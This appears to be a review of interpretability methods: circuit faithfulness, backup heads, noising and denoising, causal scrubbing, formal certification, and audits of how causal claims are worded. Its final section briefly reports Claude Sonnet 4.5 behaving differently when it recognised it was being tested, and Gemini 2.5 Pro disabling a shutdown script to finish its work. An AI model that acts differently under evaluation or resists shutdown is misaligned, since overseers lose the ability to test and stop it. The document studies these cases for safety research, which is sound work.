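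| Head | Group | Effect with Name Movers intact | Effect with Name Movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | Backup Name Mover | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | Backup Name Mover | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |

In the intact network, L10H2 has little effect and L11H2 appears harmful. Once the Name Movers are removed, both heads support the right answer, and so does L10H7, which normally does more harm than any other head.

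Three of the four backups that resemble Name Movers, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, do not follow this pattern. Their effects change by at most 0.02 when the Name Movers are ablated. These heads may do a similar job, but in this experiment they do not take over from the Name Movers. In the dose experiments of Ahmad and colleagues, two of the labelled backups also had no measurable response to the Name Movers' signal. The label "backup" therefore fits some of the eight heads better than others.

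### Why a faithful circuit can be incomplete

Wang and colleagues chose by hand which heads to knock out together, guided by what they thought the heads did. Automated methods search for circuits without that guidance, usually by noising. Chen and colleagues used AND, OR and ADDER gates to work out what such a search will miss.

A greedy search can noise one connection at a time and permanently remove any that makes no difference. At an OR gate with inputs A and B, noising A first changes nothing because B is still there, so the search discards A. Noising B then destroys the behaviour, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. The result is faithful either way, but it contains only half of the gate, and the order of the search determines which half.

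Denoising has the opposite problem. At an AND gate, restoring A alone does not bring the behaviour back, so the search discards A but leaves it at its clean value. Restoring B then brings the behaviour back, and the search keeps only B.

| Gate | Noising recovers | Denoising recovers | Smallest faithful circuit needs | Smallest circuit that passes the removal test needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All inputs | Some or none | All inputs | Any one input |
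| OR | Some or none | All inputs | Any one input | All inputs |
| ADDER | All inputs | All inputs | All inputs | All inputs |

Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients while everything else stays in place detect no effect from either input to an OR gate, because they never remove one input before testing the other. A search that also favours small circuits makes the problem worse, because dropping one input to an OR gate makes the circuit smaller without reducing faithfulness.

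Chen and colleagues ran noising and denoising together and looked for circuits that did well on both. They added this combination to three existing search methods and tested it on three tasks in GPT-2 small, comparing circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing circuits found by the combined method damaged the model more than removing circuits found by noising alone. The gain was largest for the gradient method, as the analysis predicts.

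The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of runs disagreed. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect object task, adding denoising reduced the average disagreement by about 22 connections for greedy search and 90 for a method that learns which connections to keep.

The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising, and both were more faithful than those from denoising. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to demonstrate a practical advantage for the combined circuits. Their result also means that a circuit can have a good faithfulness score while missing half of an OR gate.

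### Interactions between groups of heads

Real heads often overlap or depend on each other only in part. To measure this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues extended their interaction formula to sets of components. For two heads, let $L$ be the loss from noising:

$$L(A, B) = L(A) + L(B) + \text{xINT}(A, B).$$

The last term, the cross-interaction, is negative when the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses and positive when it is larger. An AND gate gives $1 = 1 + 1 - 1$ and an OR gate gives $1 = 0 + 0 + 1$. A larger set has one such term for every pair, every group of three and so on, so scores for individual heads cannot predict what a circuit does as a whole.

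Cross-interactions can separate heads whose individual interaction scores look alike, such as the Induction Head L5H5 and the Negative Name Mover L10H7. The cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition Head and a head that detects the repetition, such as L5H5, so each head matters less once the other is ablated. It is positive for all eight pairs of an S-Inhibition Head and a Negative Name Mover. For example, ablating the S-Inhibition Head L8H6 halves the harm that L10H7 does, from 1.25 to 0.62.

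The negative pairs are consistent with the detecting heads supplying information to the S-Inhibition Heads. They don't prove it, because removing components together cannot distinguish a path between them from an interaction between independent parts.

The same formula applies to the whole circuit and everything outside it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised both groups on 1,000 prompt pairs.

| Heads noised | Number | Loss in logit difference |
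|---|---|---|
| The circuit | 26 | 4.75 |
| All other heads | 118 | 1.44 |
| Every head | 144 | 3.68 |

Noising every head lowers the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from noising the circuit alone. Noising the other 118 heads lowers it by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is also noised, because those heads then push the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is therefore −2.52, and the total is $4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 = 3.67$, or 3.68 before rounding. The pattern held on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so it is not an artefact of averaging.

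The 118 heads therefore help the task in one condition and harm it in the other, so neither number alone describes what they contribute. The loss of 4.75 is also larger than the circuit's own contribution, because part of the loss comes from the remaining heads acting on a badly altered residual stream.

### Searching for sets instead of single heads

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, tried to build these interactions into the search for a circuit. They started from a standard example in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. The bottle would have broken without her throw, because Billy's rock would have hit it. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

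In a network, this means freezing later components so that they cannot compensate. The researchers call the frozen components witnesses, choose them at random, and average over many choices. On the indirect object task, the backup heads had a larger effect than the Name Movers under ordinary noising, 0.74 against 0.14. With witnesses, the Name Movers had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60.

Scoring every possible set is impossible, so their program, JuntaLearner, learns which sets to try:

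1. It gives every head an adjustable score, starting at zero.
2. It draws sets of heads at random, favouring those with higher scores.
3. It noises each set, with or without witnesses, and measures the damage.
4. It adjusts the scores to favour heads in the more damaging sets.
5. It repeats the process with smaller and smaller sets.

Large sets of heads expose redundant heads, because a head and its backup can both be in the same set. Smaller sets help separate the heads that matter from those that happened to be drawn with them.

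The researchers evaluate circuits in both directions. Let $Y$ be the average logit difference of the intact model, $Y_{\text{all}}$ its value after noising every candidate head, $Y_{\text{circuit}}$ after noising only the circuit, and $Y_{\text{rest}}$ after noising everything else. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{Y_{\text{rest}} - Y_{\text{all}}}{Y - Y_{\text{all}}}, \qquad \text{kill} = \frac{Y - Y_{\text{circuit}}}{Y - Y_{\text{all}}}.$$

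A third score, "net", is the kill score minus the average damage that removing the same heads does to other tasks. The subtraction is needed because a circuit can score well on removal just by including heads that every task needs.

Applying these formulas to the knockouts above gives the 26-head circuit a faithfulness of 0.61 and a kill score of 1.29. A kill score above 1 means that removing the circuit does more damage than removing everything, so *Slaying the Hydra* caps scores at 1 before averaging them.

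The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and task. The table gives average scores across circuit sizes, with more weight on small circuits.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| MAttr, a learned method that noises everything outside the circuit | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

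With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely better than noising heads separately. The tuned version does better, but the researchers used the scores in the table to choose its settings for each task, which favours it. JuntaLearner has a clearer advantage in speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for noising every head. It was slower than noising on the two smaller models.

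Training on sets rather than single heads improved all three scores on all three models, but using witnesses did not. Freezing all the eligible later heads lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it raised the net score and lowered the other two. Freezing is useful for showing that the Name Movers outrank their backups, but these results do not support it as a general way to find circuits.

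The comparison with MAttr also depends on the direction of the test. MAttr was more faithful than the single-setting JuntaLearner in eight of the 15 cases, but JuntaLearner had the higher kill score in 12. Each method did relatively well on the test that resembles its training.

### How the replacement value changes the result

A faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the ablated components. Joseph Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that scores for published circuits change with the ablation method, and scores for later circuits have done so too. For the 26 heads in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.46 using averaged activations as replacements, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a gap of 1.44 using activations from single corrupted prompts. The two experiments also altered different token positions, which may explain part of the difference.

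Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, give a more extreme example. They studied how language models label a new sentence by following examples in the prompt. Each example pairs a sentence with an arbitrary label, such as "foo" for a pleasant event and "bar" for an unpleasant one. In their account, "reader" heads find the earlier labels that match the new sentence's class, and "brake" heads work against whichever label came last.

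They kept the heads they had identified in Qwen3-4B and replaced the output of every other head at the final position. They then measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the circuit kept none of the margin, but keeping a random set of heads, or no heads at all, did no better. These averages were so far from the heads' normal outputs on this task that the test could not distinguish a good circuit from a bad one.

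Replacements from prompts with the same pair of labels worked better. The next table shows how far the margin moved from its intact value, in nats, when the replacements came from individual prompts of this kind.

| Heads kept | Symbol labels (intact margin 0.55) | Rare-word labels (intact margin 1.14) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.69 | −0.95 |
| Random set, about as large as the 79 | −0.65 | −0.98 |
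| 79 identified heads | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| 189 identified heads | +0.89 | +1.26 |

Gao and Gao say the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. The table lists 49% for symbol labels, with a wide interval of about 9% to 84%, and 59% for rare words. The circuit is clearly better than a random set, but much of the margin depends on heads outside it.

They later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are meaningful words. With all 189 heads, the circuit's margin was more than twice that of the intact model. They take this as evidence that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. However, the larger circuit is worse by the faithfulness criterion of Wang and colleagues, because its margin is further from the model's own. The omitted heads tend to suppress the right label, so leaving them out raises the margin above the intact model's. The 189 heads are more than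 sufficient to choose the right label, but they do not account for the intact model's margin of only 0.55.

How researchers treat this overshoot can decide which circuit scores better. *Slaying the Hydra* compares MAttr and JuntaLearner on a public benchmark, using two common summary measures. MAttr did better on the measure that rewards a circuit for exceeding the model's performance, and JuntaLearner did better on the one that penalises it.

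Gao and Gao's test is also limited to the final position. Every head operates normally on the examples earlier in the prompt, so the test covers how the model retrieves a label but not how it stores the information it retrieves. Gao and Gao did not test minimality in the sense of Wang and colleagues. No single reader was necessary, since removing one lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Removing 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers raised it slightly.

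Keeping a set of heads tests the set but not the connections drawn between its members. To test the connections, Gao and Gao ran a second prompt in which one example paired its label with a sentence of the other class, and copied the outputs of 20 readers from that run into the original one. With rare-word labels, this produced 60% of the change caused by switching the whole prompt. They then froze the inputs to later components and found that about a quarter of the readers' effect went through late attention heads, about two-fifths went through late MLP layers, and the rest went directly to the output. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same freezing removed none of the effect, so the route in their diagram for Qwen does not hold for every model that uses similar heads.

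### Causal scrubbing

The tests described so far check whether a set of components is enough, but a circuit hypothesis usually also includes a description of what each component carries. Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test the full hypothesis. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small diagram of variables and matches each variable to a part of the network, then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

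For example, suppose the hypothesis is that a certain head carries only whether the repeated name came first or second in the prompt. In the prompt about Mary and John, the repeated name came second. The researcher replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated prompt where the repeated name also came second, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the park, Bob gave a ball to". If the head also carries the name "John" and later heads use it, performance falls and the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

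The researcher makes replacements all the way back through the diagram. The head's output on the second prompt depends on earlier components, so the researcher also replaces their outputs with outputs from other prompts that agree on the relevant variables. For components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, the researcher uses outputs from prompts chosen at random. A single test therefore checks the hypothesis's claims about which components matter, how they are connected and what information they carry.

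In causal scrubbing, the variables keep their values and the answer should stay the same, whereas in the interchange interventions used for causal abstraction, the researcher changes a variable and predicts a new answer.

A high score is easier to get with a vague hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a head carries everything about the prompt, only the original prompt qualifies as a replacement, and the test changes nothing. Errors can also offset each other. If one replacement disrupts a head that supports the answer and another disrupts a head that opposes it, such as one of the brakes in Qwen, the average score may hardly change. Passing the test is most informative when the hypothesis allows many different replacements and the score stays high on individual prompts as well as on average.

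### Several sets that carry the same effect

If a network has redundant parts, more than one set of components may be faithful. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, looked for such sets by multiplying each head's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a gate. They fitted all the gates at once to make the model predict the right text as well as possible, then refitted them with a slight pressure to close. A head whose gate stayed open counted as facilitating the task.

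They repeated the fit ten times with different random seeds, on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the range across models of the share of heads that counted as facilitating.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

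On the syntax task, about 70% of heads appeared in at least one run's set, but almost none appeared in every set. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient sets with little overlap, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. The analysis of OR gates predicts this result for a search that favours small circuits. Mathematics has a larger stable core, which suggests that fewer of its heads have substitutes.

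The evidence has two weaknesses. Some differences between runs may arise because the fitting procedure stopped at different points, not because the network contains genuine alternatives. The gates can also suppress heads that interfere with the task, so a gated model may predict the right text better than the intact one. In that case, the open heads are sufficient for good performance, but this does not show that they reproduce what the model normally does.

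*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) approached the question by removing parts of Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed state forward from token to token instead of attending back over the text. Its heads are groups of channels that share a gate, which controls how strongly each token writes to the state. Set A contained heads whose gates respond specifically to the marker at the start of a text, and set B contained the heads with the highest activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the sets shared only 13 of 254 heads.

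The researchers removed each set and measured how many more nats this added to the prediction loss than removing random sets of the same size did. They then repeated the test without the shared heads.

| Model and predictions | A | B | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, text after the start marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
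| 2.7B, text after the start marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Both full sets matter in every row, so a researcher who used only one selection method would have missed heads that matter. But much of the effect comes from heads that the two sets share. When those heads are excluded, only the last row has two separate sets that each do more damage than random heads. In the third row, set B's effect comes almost entirely from the 13 heads it shares with A.

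Even the result in the last row could come from a single circuit rather than two alternative ones. If a behaviour needs every step of a chain, removing either the early steps or the late ones destroys it. To establish alternatives, a researcher would have to keep each set without the other and show that the behaviour survives. Jiang and Zhang's results support the narrower claim in their title, that heads picked out by one measurement should not be called *the* circuit. They propose a check that takes little work, which is to choose a second set by a different method and then ablate the parts that the two sets do not share.

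### What provable methods guarantee

All of these tests use a finite sample of inputs, and a circuit that matches the model on the sample may fail on an input just outside it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used software that can prove statements about a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. They give two guarantees, each of which allows the circuit's output to differ from the model's by at most a tolerance $\delta$.

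| Guarantee | What may vary | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Input robustness | The input, anywhere within a small distance of the chosen examples | The values that replace components outside the circuit |
| Patching robustness | The replacement values, over all those that inputs in a given region can produce | The input, which must be one of the chosen examples |

To prove the first guarantee, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. The software then either certifies that the two outputs stay within $\delta$ of each other throughout the region or fails to. For the second guarantee, the circuit and the network receive separate inputs, and the network supplies the replacement values. A single query can also cover both guarantees.

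Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits that an ordinary search had tested only on samples. All the certified circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the input region. The percentages are the shares of the sample-tested circuits that also did so.

| Images | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
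|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits are only slightly larger, so sampling had often left out a few components that matter for nearby images. The ordinary search took less than a second. Circuits found with zero or mean replacement were similarly weak when the replacement values varied, with 33% to 63% staying within the tolerance.

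These proofs cover every input in the stated region, whereas a faithfulness score is usually an average. But each region is a small neighbourhood around a particular image, and the networks are small vision models. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification software cannot handle state-of-the-art models, so no comparable guarantee exists for the language-model circuits described here.

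They also show that "minimal" has several meanings. In their toy example, six components receive two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the network combines their outputs with XOR, which cancels any value that appears twice. Component $v_1$ outputs $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ each output $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ each output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ outputs 0, so the whole network outputs $x_2$.

| Circuit | In what sense it is minimal |
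|---|---|
| $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ | Removing some one component, such as $v_1$, breaks it |
| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Removing any one component breaks it, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not |
| $v_2, v_4$ | Removing any component or group of components breaks it |
| $v_1$ | No faithful circuit is smaller |

A greedy search that stops when no single component can be removed can end at the three-component circuit, although two of its components only cancel each other. Hadad and colleagues prove that greedy search avoids this if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also give conditions on the two guarantees under which circuits have this property. Ordinary faithfulness tests do not ensure it. In the in-context learning circuit, for example, the gap between the circuit's margin and the model's was larger with 189 heads than with 79.

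A proof that a circuit is faithful does not show that it is the only faithful circuit. In the toy example, the circuits $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ share no components, and both match the network on every possible input, so a method could correctly certify either one.

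## How published claims compare with their evidence

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often published claims about neural networks go beyond the experiments behind them. They used Pearl's scheme, which sorts causal questions into three levels. The table applies the scheme to a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it does not support |
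|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses? | A classifier can predict refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusals under the tested conditions | This is the model's refusal mechanism |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse? | The change would have caused a refusal in that run | The change would work on other prompts |

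In this scheme, evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher level.

### 186 claims in 50 papers

The pilot study covered 186 claims from 50 papers, dated 2021 to 2026. Each claim received one level for the method behind it and another for its wording.

| Level | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probes, recorded activations, attention patterns | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
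| Intervention | Ablation, activation patching, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Causal scrubbing, necessity tests, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

When the evidence is a trained probe, the claim that a model "encodes" a property is two levels above that evidence, whereas patching a head does support the claim that the head "mediates" a behaviour.

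Of the 185 scored claims, 99 had a gap (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%). The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. Gaps were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so the limited space in abstracts does not explain them.

These figures are based on the strongest reading the wording allows. The annotators scored "may encode" as "encodes", and they gave "the circuit" the same score whether or not the paper later said that other circuits might exist. Twelve of the gaps depended only on the word "the" or a conventional verb. Without them, the share falls to 47.0%.

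Joshi and colleagues are also inconsistent about the level of some words. Their coding rules put "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but their checklist for other researchers puts it at association. The rules put "mediates" at the intervention level, but a table in the main text treats "key mediator" as a counterfactual claim. Putting "mediates" at the intervention level causes the study to miss an important kind of error. Suppose a paper patches a head and a representation separately and concludes that the representation mediates the head's effect. Neither experiment tests the path from the head through the representation, but a coder following the rules would record no gap, so the 53.5% leaves out this error.

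### How far the annotators agreed

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations under human oversight. Seven language models, including a fresh run of Opus, then classified the same claims. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for both the level of the wording and the gap between the two levels. Agreement on wording therefore fell below 0.6, the threshold they had set in advance for substantial agreement on methods and wording. All seven models assigned the same wording level to only about a third of the claims.

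The share of claims judged to have a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across models. Opus found gaps in 41.9% of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt and 53.5% in the original session, where it could search for papers and people helped refine the results. The confidence interval therefore understates the uncertainty, because it accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of annotator. Agreement between the models would not show that they were right, because they were trained on much of the same literature and may share its biases.

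Joshi and colleagues say the study does not measure whether researchers intended the stronger reading or whether their findings are correct. They ask readers not to cite the gap rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. One of the papers with gaps reported results that several other groups have replicated. The study is reasonable evidence that strong wording is common, but weak evidence for any exact percentage.

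In a second position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu instead checked whether papers stated the assumptions under which their causal claims would hold. None of the ten papers whose main text they searched had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Two human coders then read the abstracts and basic details of 30 more papers. They also found no such section, but these records were unlikely to reveal one. The coders judged that 19 to 26 of the 30 papers used a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions it needs. The range depends on how the researchers settled disagreements.

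This audit can miss assumptions that a paper tests without naming. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the concern that patching might activate parallel pathways, but the experiment in which Wang and colleagues found the backup heads directly tests that concern.

### Whether necessity is a counterfactual claim

The meaning of the 53.5% depends on how much an intervention can prove. In the pilot study, 36 claims rested on observation, 150 on intervention and none on counterfactual evidence. At most 36 of the 99 gaps can come from claims based on observation, so at least 63 came from interventions described in counterfactual language, such as calling a component "necessary" after ablating it.

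Joshi and colleagues argue that patching shows sufficiency and that necessity requires counterfactual evidence. For a set of components $S$ with activations $h_S$, they say that patching establishes

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(y \mid do(h_S := \tilde h_S), x)\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_x\big[p(y \mid x)\big],$$

whereas necessity would require

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0).$$

The first line means that replacing the activations with $\tilde h_S$ changes the output on average over many prompts. The second means that setting them to zero changes the output on one prompt, $x_0$. They add that the second claim needs a structural model, which describes how the variables affect one another and which of them stay fixed.

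Part of the disagreement with Heimersheim and Nanda is about terminology. If the replacement value in the first line is zero, the two lines describe the same intervention, one as an average and the other for a single prompt. "Sufficient" here means only that the intervention is enough to change the output, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda use it for a patch that restores a behaviour. They would treat a patch that destroys the behaviour as evidence of necessity. Joshi and colleagues accept that testing in both directions is a practical step towards closing the gap.

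"Necessary" also has two meanings. Heimersheim and Nanda apply it only to the run being tested. The pilot study's coding rules give a stronger example of a necessity test, which shows that no alternative achieves the same behaviour. Noising one component can support the weaker claim but not the stronger one.

The other part of the disagreement is about counterfactuals themselves. Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps:

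1. Use what happened to infer the hidden factors behind it.
2. Change the variable of interest.
3. Work out the result with the hidden factors held fixed.

Joshi and colleagues apply this to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have output if its fifth-layer activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". In their view, standard patching carries out the second step but lacks the structural model needed for the other two.

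That objection is convincing for a patient but much weaker for a fixed network. The prompt and the weights determine every activation, so there are no hidden factors to infer. The weights also specify how each later layer responds, so they provide a structural model of the activations. A researcher can rerun the Eiffel Tower prompt with the fifth-layer activations replaced. If the output is "Rome", the original run would have produced "Rome" under that change. When the model samples its words at random, the researcher also has to reuse the same random numbers.

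An experiment can therefore directly test necessity as a counterfactual claim, as long as the claim concerns a stated change to the network's own activations. Joshi and colleagues themselves list when patching matches a counterfactual as a research question. Their distinction still applies to papers that report only an average drop, because the average does not show which prompts depend on the component.

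Their objection is stronger when the claim is about a concept, such as the claim that a model would have answered a request if it had not judged the request dangerous. A researcher cannot tell from the weights which activations amount to that judgement, or what values those activations would have had without it. The researcher has to assume some link between the concept and the activations, as in causal abstraction, and cannot prove that link by rerunning the network.

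### What an exact rerun leaves open

Even for activations, "without this head" can mean several things. The formula for necessity sets the activation to zero, but replacing it with an average or with its value from another prompt is just as legitimate. The removal experiments showed that this choice can change the result a great deal.

The result also depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Pearl's method keeps the hidden factors fixed and lets everything downstream of the intervention respond, so other heads can compensate for the loss of the Name Movers. Freezing those heads measures the effect without that compensation, and neither measurement is the only correct one.

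Joshi and colleagues treat a circuit's uniqueness as a separate claim, which cannot be settled by a rerun because other circuits might produce the same behaviour. This supports their criticism of the phrase "the circuit". It also means that exact reruns would not justify all of the 63 or more claims that described interventions in counterfactual language.

Counterfactual evidence concerns one run, so it is less general than an average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching results apply only to the distribution of prompts tested. They recommend small differences between prompts when searching for components, and a wide range of prompts when confirming a circuit. A researcher who wants to predict behaviour on new inputs has to test that prediction separately.

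### The pragmatic view

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind question whether researchers should make detailed mechanistic claims their main goal. They describe moving away from complete reverse-engineering and towards problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They choose a goal and then a "proxy task", a measurable test on current models that should indicate progress towards that goal. They try simple methods first and judge a method by its results on the task.

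Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda and colleagues conclude that partial understanding was enough.

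Another of their examples did not need the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction had priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

On this view, a vector or component that reliably suppresses an unwanted behaviour can be useful even if nobody knows whether the model normally uses it. Nanda and colleagues also cite self-repair as a reason to doubt that causal interventions can give clean information about a network. They do not reject mechanistic claims, because a claim that predicts the result of an intervention can serve as a proxy task. For example, the claim that one direction mediates refusal predicts that removing it will make a model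 comply with harmful requests.

### Whether success carries over

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would fail on the real goal. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

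Both sides cite work on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that are mostly inactive at any one time. Nanda and colleagues expected classifiers built from these features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not. They conclude that testing on tasks is valuable, because better scores for reconstructing activations had not predicted how useful the features would be. Joshi and colleagues attribute the failure to training data that did not determine which features should generalise. They say that causal theory can make such failures predictable. The evidence so far is stronger for the theory's ability to explain known failures than for its ability to prevent new ones, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated it by making predictions in advance.

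The Sonnet example also shows where the pragmatic view needs a causal claim. The researchers wanted to learn how the model would behave if it did not recognise the test, not only to change its behaviour, so measuring the change was not enough. Subtracting the vector had to work by reducing awareness. It might instead have encouraged misaligned behaviour directly, in which case the 8% would partly reflect the intervention. Nanda and colleagues consider this unlikely but call it an important possibility to check. Checking it means testing whether awareness mediates the effect of the subtraction.

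In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding networks, arguing that understanding the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on. The Sonnet case gives some support to this argument, although the check needed in that case is much narrower than a full account of the model.

### Matching the standard to the purpose

Joshi and colleagues accept that different uses need different amounts of detail. They suggest that steering may need only the right group of directions, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires separating individual elements. Lin and Liu likewise apply their disclosure rules only to papers that make causal claims. The two standards conflict less once the purpose is clear:

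| Purpose | Evidence that is enough | Is evidence of a path needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a behaviour on familiar kinds of input | Good results on new examples, compared with simpler methods and with side effects measured | No |
| Explaining one output | A rerun of that prompt with a stated replacement value | Only if the explanation includes an intermediate step |
| Using a steered model to learn how the unsteered one would behave | Evidence that steering changes the intended factor and does not affect the behaviour by another route | Yes |
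| Claiming that a head acts through a representation | Freezing and replay of the representation after a change to the head | Yes |
| Relying on a method for new kinds of input or new models | Tests in varied conditions and a reason to expect the same mechanism | It helps, but is not enough |

The last purpose is the hardest to satisfy. Researchers can test the method directly on new inputs if they can collect examples, but they cannot test it on models that do not exist yet, which are the ones Nanda and colleagues most want to prepare for. Evidence that a current model uses a path does not guarantee that the next model will use it, but researchers will know to check for it.
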